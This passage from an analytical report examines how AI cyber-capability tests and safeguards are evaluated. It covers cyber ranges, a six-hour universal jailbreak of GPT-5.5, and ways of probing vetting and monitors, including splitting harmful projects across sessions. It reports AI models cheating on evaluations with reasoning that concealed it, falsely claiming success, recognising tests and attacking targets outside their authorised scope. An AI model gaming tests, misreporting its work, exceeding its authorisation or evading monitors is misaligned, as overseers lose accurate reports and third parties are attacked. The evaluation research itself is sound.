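Here the vendor published a more alarming result than the outside tester, most likely because it put more effort into its test. OpenAI let the model run up to 64 assistant agents at its highest reasoning setting, with access to the web. Irregular worked in an isolated environment without public internet access and had 226 challenges to get through. Vendors have reasons to flatter their products, but they also have more computing power and know better how to get the most out of a model. Outside testers who find no dangerous ability may therefore have stopped too early.

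OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, a level that includes the ability to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI later said that the Zero Energy results supported that rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Irregular's other tests measure different kinds of skill separately. CyScenarioBench consists of long attacks in which the model must plan and recover from mistakes. The average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Atomic Challenges covers narrower skills, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at two of the three types: attacking simulated networks, and finding and exploiting flaws.

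Scores on the third type, evading detection, hardly changed. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. GPT-5.5 had scored 54% in April, though Irregular may have changed the set of challenges since then. If the plateau is real, it suggests that models have become much better at breaking in but not much better at staying unnoticed. That would be among the more useful findings for defenders, and a single overall score would have hidden it.

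### Usefulness to defenders

Finding flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so some of the attack results are also evidence that a model can help with defence. But defenders also have to recognise an attack among thousands of harmless events, ignore false alarms, and repair software without breaking it. A benchmark needs plenty of harmless material to test those abilities, and CyberGym has none.

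A made-up example shows why harmless material matters. Suppose a company scans 10,000 pieces of code, of which 20 contain a serious flaw. Its tool catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,980 sound pieces. The company's engineers then receive about 100 false reports along with the 18 real ones, and spend most of their time on the false ones. If the tool wrongly flagged 5% of the sound pieces, its score on a benchmark like CyberGym would stay the same, but there would be about 500 false reports, and the engineers might well stop reading them.

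The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts and published results on detection and judgement. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when XBOW also gave it the source code. Mythos Preview also found real ways out of a protective sandbox in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chromium browser, where earlier models had produced only false alarms.

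XBOW's main chart shows the ratio of flaws found to flaws missed, which was about 11 for Mythos Preview and about 7.5 for GPT-5.5. This means Mythos Preview found about 92% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 about 88%. Both measures are correct, but the ratio makes the difference look larger. A company worried about the one flaw it has missed may prefer the ratio, while a company choosing between two subscriptions will probably care more about the four percentage points.

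Mythos Preview did worse on tasks that required judgement. XBOW rated it only "fair" at threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). It rated the model "mediocre" at deciding whether a command was safe to run, saying its answers were technically right but practically wrong. An agent working inside a company's live systems makes such decisions constantly, and none of AISI's attack tests would have revealed the weakness.

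The same test also covered cost, which Microsoft left vague for its own product. XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced results as good as Mythos Preview's, or better, for less money. It also found that access to a running system helped more than access to source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. Someone who buys a tool because of its code-reading score may therefore get less from it than expected if the tool cannot interact with a running system.

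XBOW sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in how readers think about such tools. Simbian and Amazon Web Services, which have each published a defensive benchmark, have a similar interest because they sell security products. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis also rank models on security work, but their business is testing models. A firm that deals with attacks every day may well write more realistic tasks than a general testing firm, but it can also choose tasks that suit its own product. Readers can guard against this only if the firm publishes enough of its tasks and scoring.

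Some aspects of patching are easier to test than judgement. The tester runs the input that used to trigger the flaw and checks that it no longer does, then runs the program's ordinary tests to check that everything else still works. The second check is essential because a model could otherwise pass by making a video player refuse to open any video. A patch can pass both checks and still let through a slightly different harmful input. CyberGym reports incomplete patches in which human developers made this mistake.

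Vendors sometimes present figures that look like measures of defensive skill but mostly measure whether the model is allowed to do the work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 100% of tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for defenders. The company ran this evaluation to check that its safeguards didn't interfere with legitimate work. The result is encouraging on that point, but it doesn't establish that the patches were good.

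Defenders also need a model to report its work honestly. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI, the model falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. The task wasn't about security, but the result should worry anyone planning to let a model close its own bug reports. On Apollo's other tests of concealment, GPT-5.5 showed no deceptive actions.

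Some of the best evidence comes from organisations trying models on their own systems. AISI had several leading models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform, and every model found something worth patching. The copy had the same detection systems as the real platform, so the exercise also tested whether AISI would notice an attack by these models. One basic commercial alerting product did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. Any large customer could run the same exercise on its own systems. The results would be more useful to that customer than a leaderboard, though they would reveal little about other networks.

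### Do the safeguards hold?

Testers want a model's safeguards off when they measure its skill, but to measure the safeguards themselves, they need them on, exactly as customers will get them. Testing the safeguards in that form has proved surprisingly hard.

AISI tested the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5 before its general release in April 2026. OpenAI supplied a set of malicious requests that the model should refuse. AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on many requests. The jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden material for every request in the set, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

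OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI could not confirm that the final version worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI also hired or invited other outside experts to attack the safeguards, and reports that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak those experts had found and verified. This is reassuring about those jailbreaks, but the public has no independent evidence on whether the final version stopped AISI's.

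OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this in its system card, even though it makes the company look bad. The disclosure is far more informative than Microsoft's sentence about critical findings, because readers learn that a jailbreak existed, how broadly it worked, how long it took to develop, and that the retest failed. These details give an attacker little help beyond the encouragement of knowing that a jailbreak is possible.

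The six-hour figure is especially useful. Breaking a safeguard proves that the tested version was breakable, but failing to break it proves only that it resisted those testers for that long. A report of "no jailbreak found" is therefore nearly useless if it omits the testing time.

Average refusal rates can mislead in a similar way, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it refuses 100 times in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An attacker with 100 attempts would therefore succeed at least once about 63% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a stricter measure, under which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's allotted attempts.

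### When the model is supposed to say yes

All these tests are designed on the assumption that the model should refuse. With a deliberately permissive model, refusal is no longer the main barrier, and OpenAI's own figures show that completion rates depend heavily on the type of account. Under ordinary access, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write exploits that prove a flaw is real, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. For cyber red-teaming, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

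A criminal who obtains the right account therefore has little need for a jailbreak, because OpenAI has set the model to write exploits for that customer. Even under Daybreak Blue, though, the model fully completed only 3.5% of requests in OpenAI's test of advanced and less restricted work. On what appears to be the same test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. As a vendor allows more of this work, public safety depends more on which customers it approves and what misuse it detects.

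A test that sends one bad request at a time and counts the refusals would miss three risks in OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra. Somebody might steal a trusted customer's account. A genuine customer might use the model on systems outside the agreed scope. A patient attacker might split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several sessions, accounts or products.

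OpenAI monitored the use of GPT-5.5 in stages. A fast classifier picked out conversations about security, then a slower model judged each response and blocked the riskiest. When an account crossed certain thresholds, OpenAI could review it automatically or by hand, then restrict or ban it. Customers in the trusted-access programme could get help that these monitors blocked for everyone else, so preventing misuse by those customers depends largely on the initial vetting and later account reviews.

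Outsiders could test much of this if the vendor agreed. To test vetting, they could apply for access as invented companies with plausible websites and count how many were approved. To test account security, they could take over a cooperating customer's account and measure how long the vendor took to notice the change in behaviour. To test monitoring, they could split a harmful-looking project into small pieces, carry it out against machines in a closed laboratory, and record how far they got before anyone intervened. They would also need to run legitimate projects to check whether the vendor was suspending harmless customers as well.

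Published evidence of this kind is scarce. The outside safeguard tests in the GPT-5.5 system card concern jailbreaks, and the card gives the number of hours it took to get the model past its refusals. OpenAI also describes its vetting programme and account reviews there, but gives no outside results on how many unsuitable applicants get in, how quickly it catches a stolen account, or how long it takes to get hold of an account on which the model wouldn't refuse.

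Another danger is that the agent goes beyond what its user has authorised. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI says that one developer interface has no such monitoring, and that on another the monitor cannot connect certain requests to each other or stop the agent automatically. It also says that the monitor runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before the monitor reacts. Outside testers could measure that delay by giving an agent a fake network with a forbidden section and timing how long it can stay there before the monitor intervenes.

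Even a very cooperative vendor could not make everything testable. Monitoring depends on thresholds that change, on human reviewers who may be more alert when they know a test is under way, and on patterns in millions of real conversations that outsiders cannot see for privacy reasons. Testers can count how many of the criminals they simulate are caught by the vendor, but not how many real ones it has missed.

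| Question | Test | What a good result shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model have a particular attack skill? | Capture-the-flag tasks | It can solve contained problems of that type | Whether it can combine those skills in a real attack |
| Can it carry out a whole attack alone? | Cyber ranges such as The Last Ones and Zero Energy | It can take over a network built like the range | Whether it would succeed against alert defenders and messier systems |
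| Can it break into real products? | FrontierCyber | It can find and exploit flaws in the products it solved | Whether the products it failed to break are safe |
| Does it help defenders? | Detection and patching tests that include harmless material | It catches or repairs real problems with a tolerable number of false alarms | How well it will work on a particular customer's systems |
| Do refusals and filters hold? | Timed attempts by experts to break them | They resisted those experts for that long | Whether a longer or cleverer attempt would succeed |
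| Do vetting and monitoring stop misuse? | Fake applications and staged misuse, with the vendor's consent | The vendor caught the staged cases | How many real criminals it has missed |

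## How far can outside test results be trusted?

Ten attempts at a cyber range are too few to rank two models. When the AI Security Institute first tested Mythos Preview, the model completed The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten, according to one published score. Chance could easily produce a gap of one success, so these scores don't show that Mythos Preview is the better attacker. Even when testers are competent and honest, other errors can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

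### Small samples

Suppose Mythos Preview's true success rate, the one a tester would find after thousands of attempts, were only 7%. It would still succeed three or more times in ten about 3% of the time. If the true rate were 65%, it would do as badly as three in ten about equally rarely. Statisticians usually treat the rates between such limits as compatible with the result, and call the range a 95% confidence interval. The same calculation gives these ranges for other published results:

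| Model and range | Successes | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones (one of its published scores) | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

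The ranges for GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint overlap almost completely. Even the rise from three successes to six between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If both had the same ability, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one never did, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

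GPT-5.4's result is the easiest to misuse. A vendor could truthfully write that the model never took over the network, although failing all ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of nearly one in three. Small samples can mislead in either direction, but a report of no successes tends to make a model look safer than the evidence warrants. AISI's step counts reduce this problem.

A tester would need about 300 attempts per model to reliably distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 20%. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of one full-length range run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the comparison would cost roughly $25,000 per model. All those attempts would still be on one simulated network, which might suit one model better than the other. AISI treats comparisons on its ranges as weaker evidence than those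 on its narrow tasks because it has far fewer ranges.

Testers can at least publish the uncertainty in their results. OpenAI reports that in AISI's tests on expert tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7%, plus or minus 15.9 points, and GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%, plus or minus 19.2. With 105 independent attempts, GPT-5.5's margin would be only about nine points. AISI's margin is wider, presumably because a model tends to solve or fail the same task each time, so five attempts at one task provide less information than single attempts at five tasks. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that keeps running tests where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

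Vendors' own tests have the same problem. OpenAI gave its models 16 trials on each of 15 simulated attack scenarios and recorded a pass if any trial succeeded. That rule suits a test for dangerous capabilities, but a model with a 5% chance of success on each trial would pass about 56% of the time, so the result can easily change by luck. GPT-5.3-Codex passed a scenario about getting around a firewall, the later GPT-5.4 failed it, and GPT-5.5 passed it again. That failure alone doesn't show that GPT-5.4 had lost the skill.

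### What "cannot" means under a token budget

A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or it may have run out of tokens. Testers set token limits to keep costs down, and until late 2025 the limits made little difference because most models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. By March 2026 that had changed, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

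AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding a little over five points. At that pace, the next five points would require 100 million tokens per attempt, and the five after that 200 million.

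A small token budget lowers measured performance most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. It also estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of task the best models can complete 80% of the time from about two hours of expert work to about 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which takes an expert 12 hours, but the larger budget clearly lets models complete longer tasks. Models also appear to improve faster at the larger budget, where AISI's trend line for those released over the previous year was about 60% steeper.

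Given these results, a failed test shows at most that the model did not succeed with a particular budget and harness. The evidence that it cannot do the task is stronger if the success rate stops rising as the tester increases the budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots success against budget for models that AISI had tested. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, which is fairly good evidence that it lacked some necessary ability. Mythos Preview also levelled off, but at a high score.

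On the narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, but the test for "still improving" was lenient. McFadyen and colleagues required only that the gain over the last doubling of tokens be equivalent to one percentage point per tenfold increase. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, two more successes during that doubling would have been enough. The finding rules out a claim that these models had reached their ceiling, but some of them may have been close to it.

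More tokens do not always help much. In the same paper, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only about 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test. Rankings can also stay the same when the budget changes. When AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, it matched them to the same closed models whether the budget was 2.5 million or 50 million tokens per attempt. A small budget can therefore be adequate for comparing models and still be badly misleading about what an attacker could do with one of them.

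Testers can also make a model look more capable than it would be in use by telling it whether each answer is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The cyber tests also gave this feedback. It is fairly realistic for attacks, since an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. But a defender looking for flaws in a large codebase gets no signal that the search is complete.

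A vendor's tests can have too small a budget, just as an outsider's can, and the vendor benefits if a dangerous skill doesn't show up. But the vendor also has the computing power to test with a larger budget, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can still afford some testing. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token budget cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, though the total grows because AISI needs many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI is now trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative answer, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones.

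### Models that cheat or recognise the test

A model can also get the right answer without using the skill that the tester wanted to measure. In cyber tests, AISI counts it as cheating when a model takes a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

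| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines that were not the target, including the one they were running on, or probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer.

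The hidden string in a capture-the-flag task is the same whether the model solved the task or looked up the answer. AISI therefore examines transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, which show whether it searched for a published solution. AISI used another AI model to search the transcripts for cheating, after testing that model on examples that people had found. This AI monitor can miss cases, so the rates above are lower bounds. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them. This is reassuring, but manual review can miss cases too.

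Asking a model about its own cheating is a poor way to check for it. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their visible reasoning was also an unreliable guide to what they had done. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40%.

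GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made one outside evaluation almost useless. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, tested it on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR wanted to estimate how long a task, in human working time, the model could complete half the time. The answer depended on what METR did with the runs in which the model cheated, as R&D World reported:

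| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The top of that range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR declined to treat any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

Undetected cheating makes a model look more skilled, and so more dangerous, than it is at the task being tested. But counting every cheat as a failure can understate the model's skill, because it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable. A model that gets the answer by breaking into the testing software has failed the exercise but shown a real hacking skill. A customer who wants dependable work and an official worried about attacks may reasonably score the same run differently.

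Transcripts also reveal faulty tests, which usually make a model look weaker than it is. AISI notes that its agent tests depend on a lot of other software, so bugs can arise in many places. One task in its cheating study was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and on a score sheet, failing it would look like any other failure. But a run can use tens of millions of tokens, and testers may not have time to read that much carefully before a launch. To speed this up, AISI released Transect, a tool that helps reviewers follow an agent's actions and decide which parts to read closely.

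Vendors' own tests are open to the same cheating, as Tencent found on CyberGym. Outsiders who see only the final score have to trust that the vendor read the transcripts.

A model might also look safer than it is if it recognises a test and responds by behaving well or hiding its skills. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 gave fairly clear written signs of recognising a test of its behaviour in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. Forkast reported that Apollo's figure for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort was 41.1%, but the two measurements may not be directly comparable. Apollo did look for hidden skills in GPT-5.5 by giving it a reason to score below 50% on one test. The model scored 99.6%, but it often showed signs of knowing what the test was for, which makes the result weaker evidence that it doesn't hide its skills.

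Tests of whether an agent stays within its authorised scope have produced conflicting results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct because the situations differed, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would have concluded that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope.

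### Tests that every model passes

Suppose a government wants to delay a new model if it is much better at cyberattacks than the models already on sale. If those models score 100% on the chosen test, the new one will probably score 100% too, whether it is slightly or vastly better. The test therefore cannot help the government decide whether to delay the model.

Security tests are reaching this point quickly. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin said that its agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and called those benchmarks "useless". Armadin sells AI security testing, so Slater has an interest in making this claim, but testers with less to gain have seen the same trend. OpenAI skipped its professional-level capture-the-flag tasks for GPT-5.5 Pro because the ordinary GPT-5.5 had already reached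 the top of the scale.

Harder tests have not stayed difficult for long either. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* introduced a set of long attack scenarios that no model had solved. Irregular's current scenario test, CyScenarioBench, appears to be based on that set. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, had an average success rate of 9% on CyScenarioBench, and GPT-5.5 reached 26% in April. By September, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and, as Irregular reported, solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Irregular had changed the number of scenarios between these tests, but that can hardly explain such a large rise. Two successive models have also already solved AISI's Zero Energy range.

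A saturated test, on which models already score at or near the maximum, can't show that a new model is more dangerous than its predecessor. On an old, public test, memorised answers can also make a model look more skilled than it is. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's results for the model were 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for exploiting flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Some of the gap may come from harder flaws in the new set rather than memorisation, but the 100% was still a poor guide to the model's performance on fresh software.

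Vendors' and outsiders' tests both become saturated, and both groups can respond with newer material. Outsiders can also keep their tasks secret. Irregular keeps its tests of single skills secret and avoids overlap with public challenges, according to its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Secrecy makes memorised answers less likely, but it prevents readers from checking whether the tasks are any good.

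Testers can keep a test useful for longer, and more cheaply, by recording more than passes and failures. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra still differ in time and cost. Irregular also calculates the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. According to OpenAI, that cost was 2.7 times lower for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 on CyScenarioBench. A lower cost matters for safety because an attacker can try more targets with the same money.

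### The version that customers get

Outsiders who test a model before release may receive a version that differs from the final product. In the clearest case, AISI's report on the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview understated what the newer one could do. An early checkpoint usually makes a model look less dangerous, because further training tends to add skill. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI what it called a "representative launch checkpoint" and another version that refused less. METR did better with GPT-5.6 Sol, receiving the final checkpoint. A vendor can always test the final version itself, though it may be tempted to reuse earlier results when a launch date is close.

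Changes to the safeguards, by contrast, usually make the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do without a jailbreak, because the cyber filters are off and, in some tests, AISI deliberately allows internet access. Even a permissive variant such as GPT-5.5-Cyber may have had further training that the tested model lacked.

Safeguards can also vary between customers of the same product. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, and that the company applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. An outside tester with an account in good standing might therefore get more help from the model than a suspected criminal would. But a criminal who had avoided suspicion would get the same treatment as the tester, so the tester's result is probably more useful for judging the danger than one from a restricted account.

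The harness is another source of mismatch. AISI generally uses a simple one, so its tests probably underestimate what a skilled attacker could get out of the model. AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune the harness for them. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness, which should reduce this problem. A vendor's own test can overestimate what customers can get out of the model if it uses a better harness than they will have.

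An outsider can download the same open-weight model as everyone else, and can download it again years later. But test results may not apply to the model in use, because people can retrain it or remove its refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals were so weak that AISI got past them by repeating the request a few times.

Simulated networks differ from real ones too, mostly in ways that make models look more dangerous. AISI's ranges still lacked active defenders in July 2026, and nobody responded to alarms in Zero Energy either. OpenAI's own scenarios mostly test the attack as well, but in one, OpenAI temporarily locks the model out if it triggers too many defences at once. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed that scenario, and GPT-5.5 passed it at least once in 16 trials.

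Nobody knows how much a good defence team would lower the scores. It would probably stop some attacks, because Irregular has seen little progress in evading detection. But a basic alerting product like the one AISI tried on its research platform might make almost no difference.

A tester could catch many differences between versions by repeating a small part of the test on the released product, but would again need the vendor's approval if the release is gated.

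## When is an outside tester independent?

Microsoft described the unnamed assessor of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash as independent. The word could fit a firm that Microsoft picked, paid and briefed, and whose report it was free to keep to itself. It could also fit a body with none of those ties. Most testers are independent in some respects and dependent in others, and five questions bring out the difference:

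1. Who chooses the tester? A vendor can avoid firms known for difficult tests, and can hire someone else next time.
2. Who pays? A firm that lives on vendors' fees has a reason to keep vendors happy, even if no single fee depends on a result.
3. Who sets the scope? A careful tester will still miss the main danger if the contract covers a chat window and customers will run the model as an agent.
4. What access does the tester get, and for how long?
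5. Who controls publication? A harsh report that only the vendor reads does nothing for the hospital that an intruder might attack.

The answers differ a great deal between the testers that have appeared so far:

| Question | Irregular, working for OpenAI | AI Security Institute | CyberGym leaderboard | Uninvited researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | OpenAI | The institute, if the vendor agrees | Entrants put themselves forward | The researcher |
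| Who pays? | OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors | The British government | Each entrant pays for its own run | The researcher |
| Who sets the scope? | Irregular picks its tests, within a contract | The institute, sometimes using the vendor's material | The Berkeley team | The researcher |
| What access? | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | The entrant's final inputs only | Whatever a customer gets |
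| Who controls publication? | Irregular, after OpenAI's approval | The institute, though vendors also report its results | The entrant, who can keep a poor score private | The researcher |

The government institute is financially much more independent than the firm, but it still needs vendors to hand over unreleased models, and a vendor that disliked a report could be slower to cooperate next time. When the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI also supplied the malicious requests. A government also has its own interests, since it may want to attract AI companies or use their models for security work.

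Researchers whom the vendor did not invite meet every criterion for independence best, except access to the model. A gated release shuts them out, so the public loses its most independent testers.

### How much the tester can see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access. Each combines access to the model with information about it:

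| Level | What the tester receives | What the tester can conclude | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access (sending requests and reading the outputs) and minimal information | The model can do what it did in the tests, and has any obvious weaknesses they exposed | Whether better prompts would have drawn out more |
| AL2 | Grey-box access (some view of the model's internal numbers, and the ability to retrain it on chosen data) and substantial information | How likely rare outputs are, and whether retraining brings out a hidden skill | Whether dangers remain that only a full view of the internals would expose |
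| AL3 | White-box access (full view of the internals, and freer retraining) and comprehensive information | The most confident estimate of what the model could do and how its safeguards might fail | Whether anyone will find a method that the tester did not try |

Charnock and colleagues count access to a version without refusal training as black-box access, the lowest level, provided the tester sees only its outputs. The AI Security Institute's attack tests with safeguards off can therefore count as black-box testing, and they were enough to establish that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over Zero Energy. Black-box access works well for proving that a model has a dangerous skill but is much weaker for proving that it lacks one.

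Grey-box access helps with the second problem. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A tester who can read the model's probabilities for each possible next token may be able to estimate the risk without thousands of attempts. Retraining helps show whether a model is refusing a task or lacks the skill for it. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash's three zeros on exploit writing could mean either, and an assessor could have retrained the model on a set of exploit tasks to see whether its scores rose.

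White-box access goes further by letting testers alter the model's internal state while it runs. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods exposed dangerous behaviour that testers had missed when they looked only at inputs and outputs. Testers can also examine the safety filters separately from the model. This access increases the risk to the vendor, because someone who has it might be able to reconstruct parts of the model or leak a way past its filters. Charnock and colleagues think vendors can manage that risk by keeping the parameters on their own servers or having testers work on site.

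Information about the product can matter as much as access to the model. Some testers get very little, as when OpenAI merely assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At most, a tester gets the vendor's full test reports, its red team's transcripts and the design of the harness. An assessor with complete white-box access to MAI-Cyber-1-Flash could still have learned little about MDASH, the system that includes both that model and GPT-5.4. Microsoft may have needed OpenAI's consent to let anyone inspect GPT-5.4.

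A short testing period limits what a tester can do at any level. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. The AI Security Institute later spent four days on GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. In three weeks or less, testers can usually run existing tests but cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. Longer access can delay the release and gives the vendor more time to change the model after testing has begun.

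Charnock and colleagues suggest the first level for minor updates, the second for significant jumps in capability, and the third for step-changes or releases that depend on the result. Under that scheme, a variant like GPT-5.5-Cyber might need only the first level for its attack skills, because outsiders had already tested the underlying model. The case for the second level is stronger for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for additional skill. Neither level would cover customer vetting, which is not part of the model.

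### Checking the vendor's work, or adding to it

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides outside assessment into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, an outside tester checks the vendor's own work. The tester might rerun a test, review whether it measures what the vendor thinks it measures, or assess whether the results support the decision to release. Rerunning Microsoft's saved CyberGym inputs or reviewing its scoring rule would have been confirmation.

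A robustness assessment uses the outsider's own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Irregular's FrontierCyber and the AI Security Institute's ranges are examples. If the results agree with the vendor's, readers can be more confident that they don't depend on one harness or one set of tasks. But such a test may leave the vendor's headline figure unchecked, as probably happened with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash.

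In supplementation, a vendor that lacks expertise or staff has an outside firm design or run part of the vendor's own assessment. This can improve the assessment considerably but doesn't make it independent. A vendor can call all three functions "third-party assessment" in a press release, and readers who aren't told which one took place will tend to assume the most reassuring.

It is sometimes better for a vendor to have outsiders confirm its own tests than to have them run new ones. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it retrained them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with outside assessors over several weeks, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Their advice changed the final experiment. OpenAI also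 published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others, so readers could see where the assessors and the company disagreed.

### What the contract allows

In the same article, OpenAI set out its terms for outsiders who test its models before release and included excerpts from the contracts. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It promises that payment never depends on the results. It also reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

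The first ground is easy to defend, because a tester may have seen trade secrets or an unpatched flaw. Approval for accuracy is more troubling. A company can usefully point out errors, but testers and vendors often disagree about what is accurate, such as whether a harness was good enough to support a conclusion. OpenAI could put its objection on record with only a right to comment. Its right to approve also lets it hold up the report until the tester gives way. OpenAI names reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that it has cleared, and the published results on GPT-6 Astra are not flattering, but outsiders can't tell how many reports or paragraphs it didn't clear.

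The contract excerpts treat the outputs of "Non-Public Models" as confidential, and define these as models not yet released to the general public when the tester wants to publish. For an ordinary model, that restriction loosens at launch. But a gated security-specialised model such as GPT-6 Cyber might never be released to the general public, so under this wording a tester could need OpenAI's written approval to publish long after customers had started using it. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, which is a very long time in this field, and makes an exception for trade secrets.

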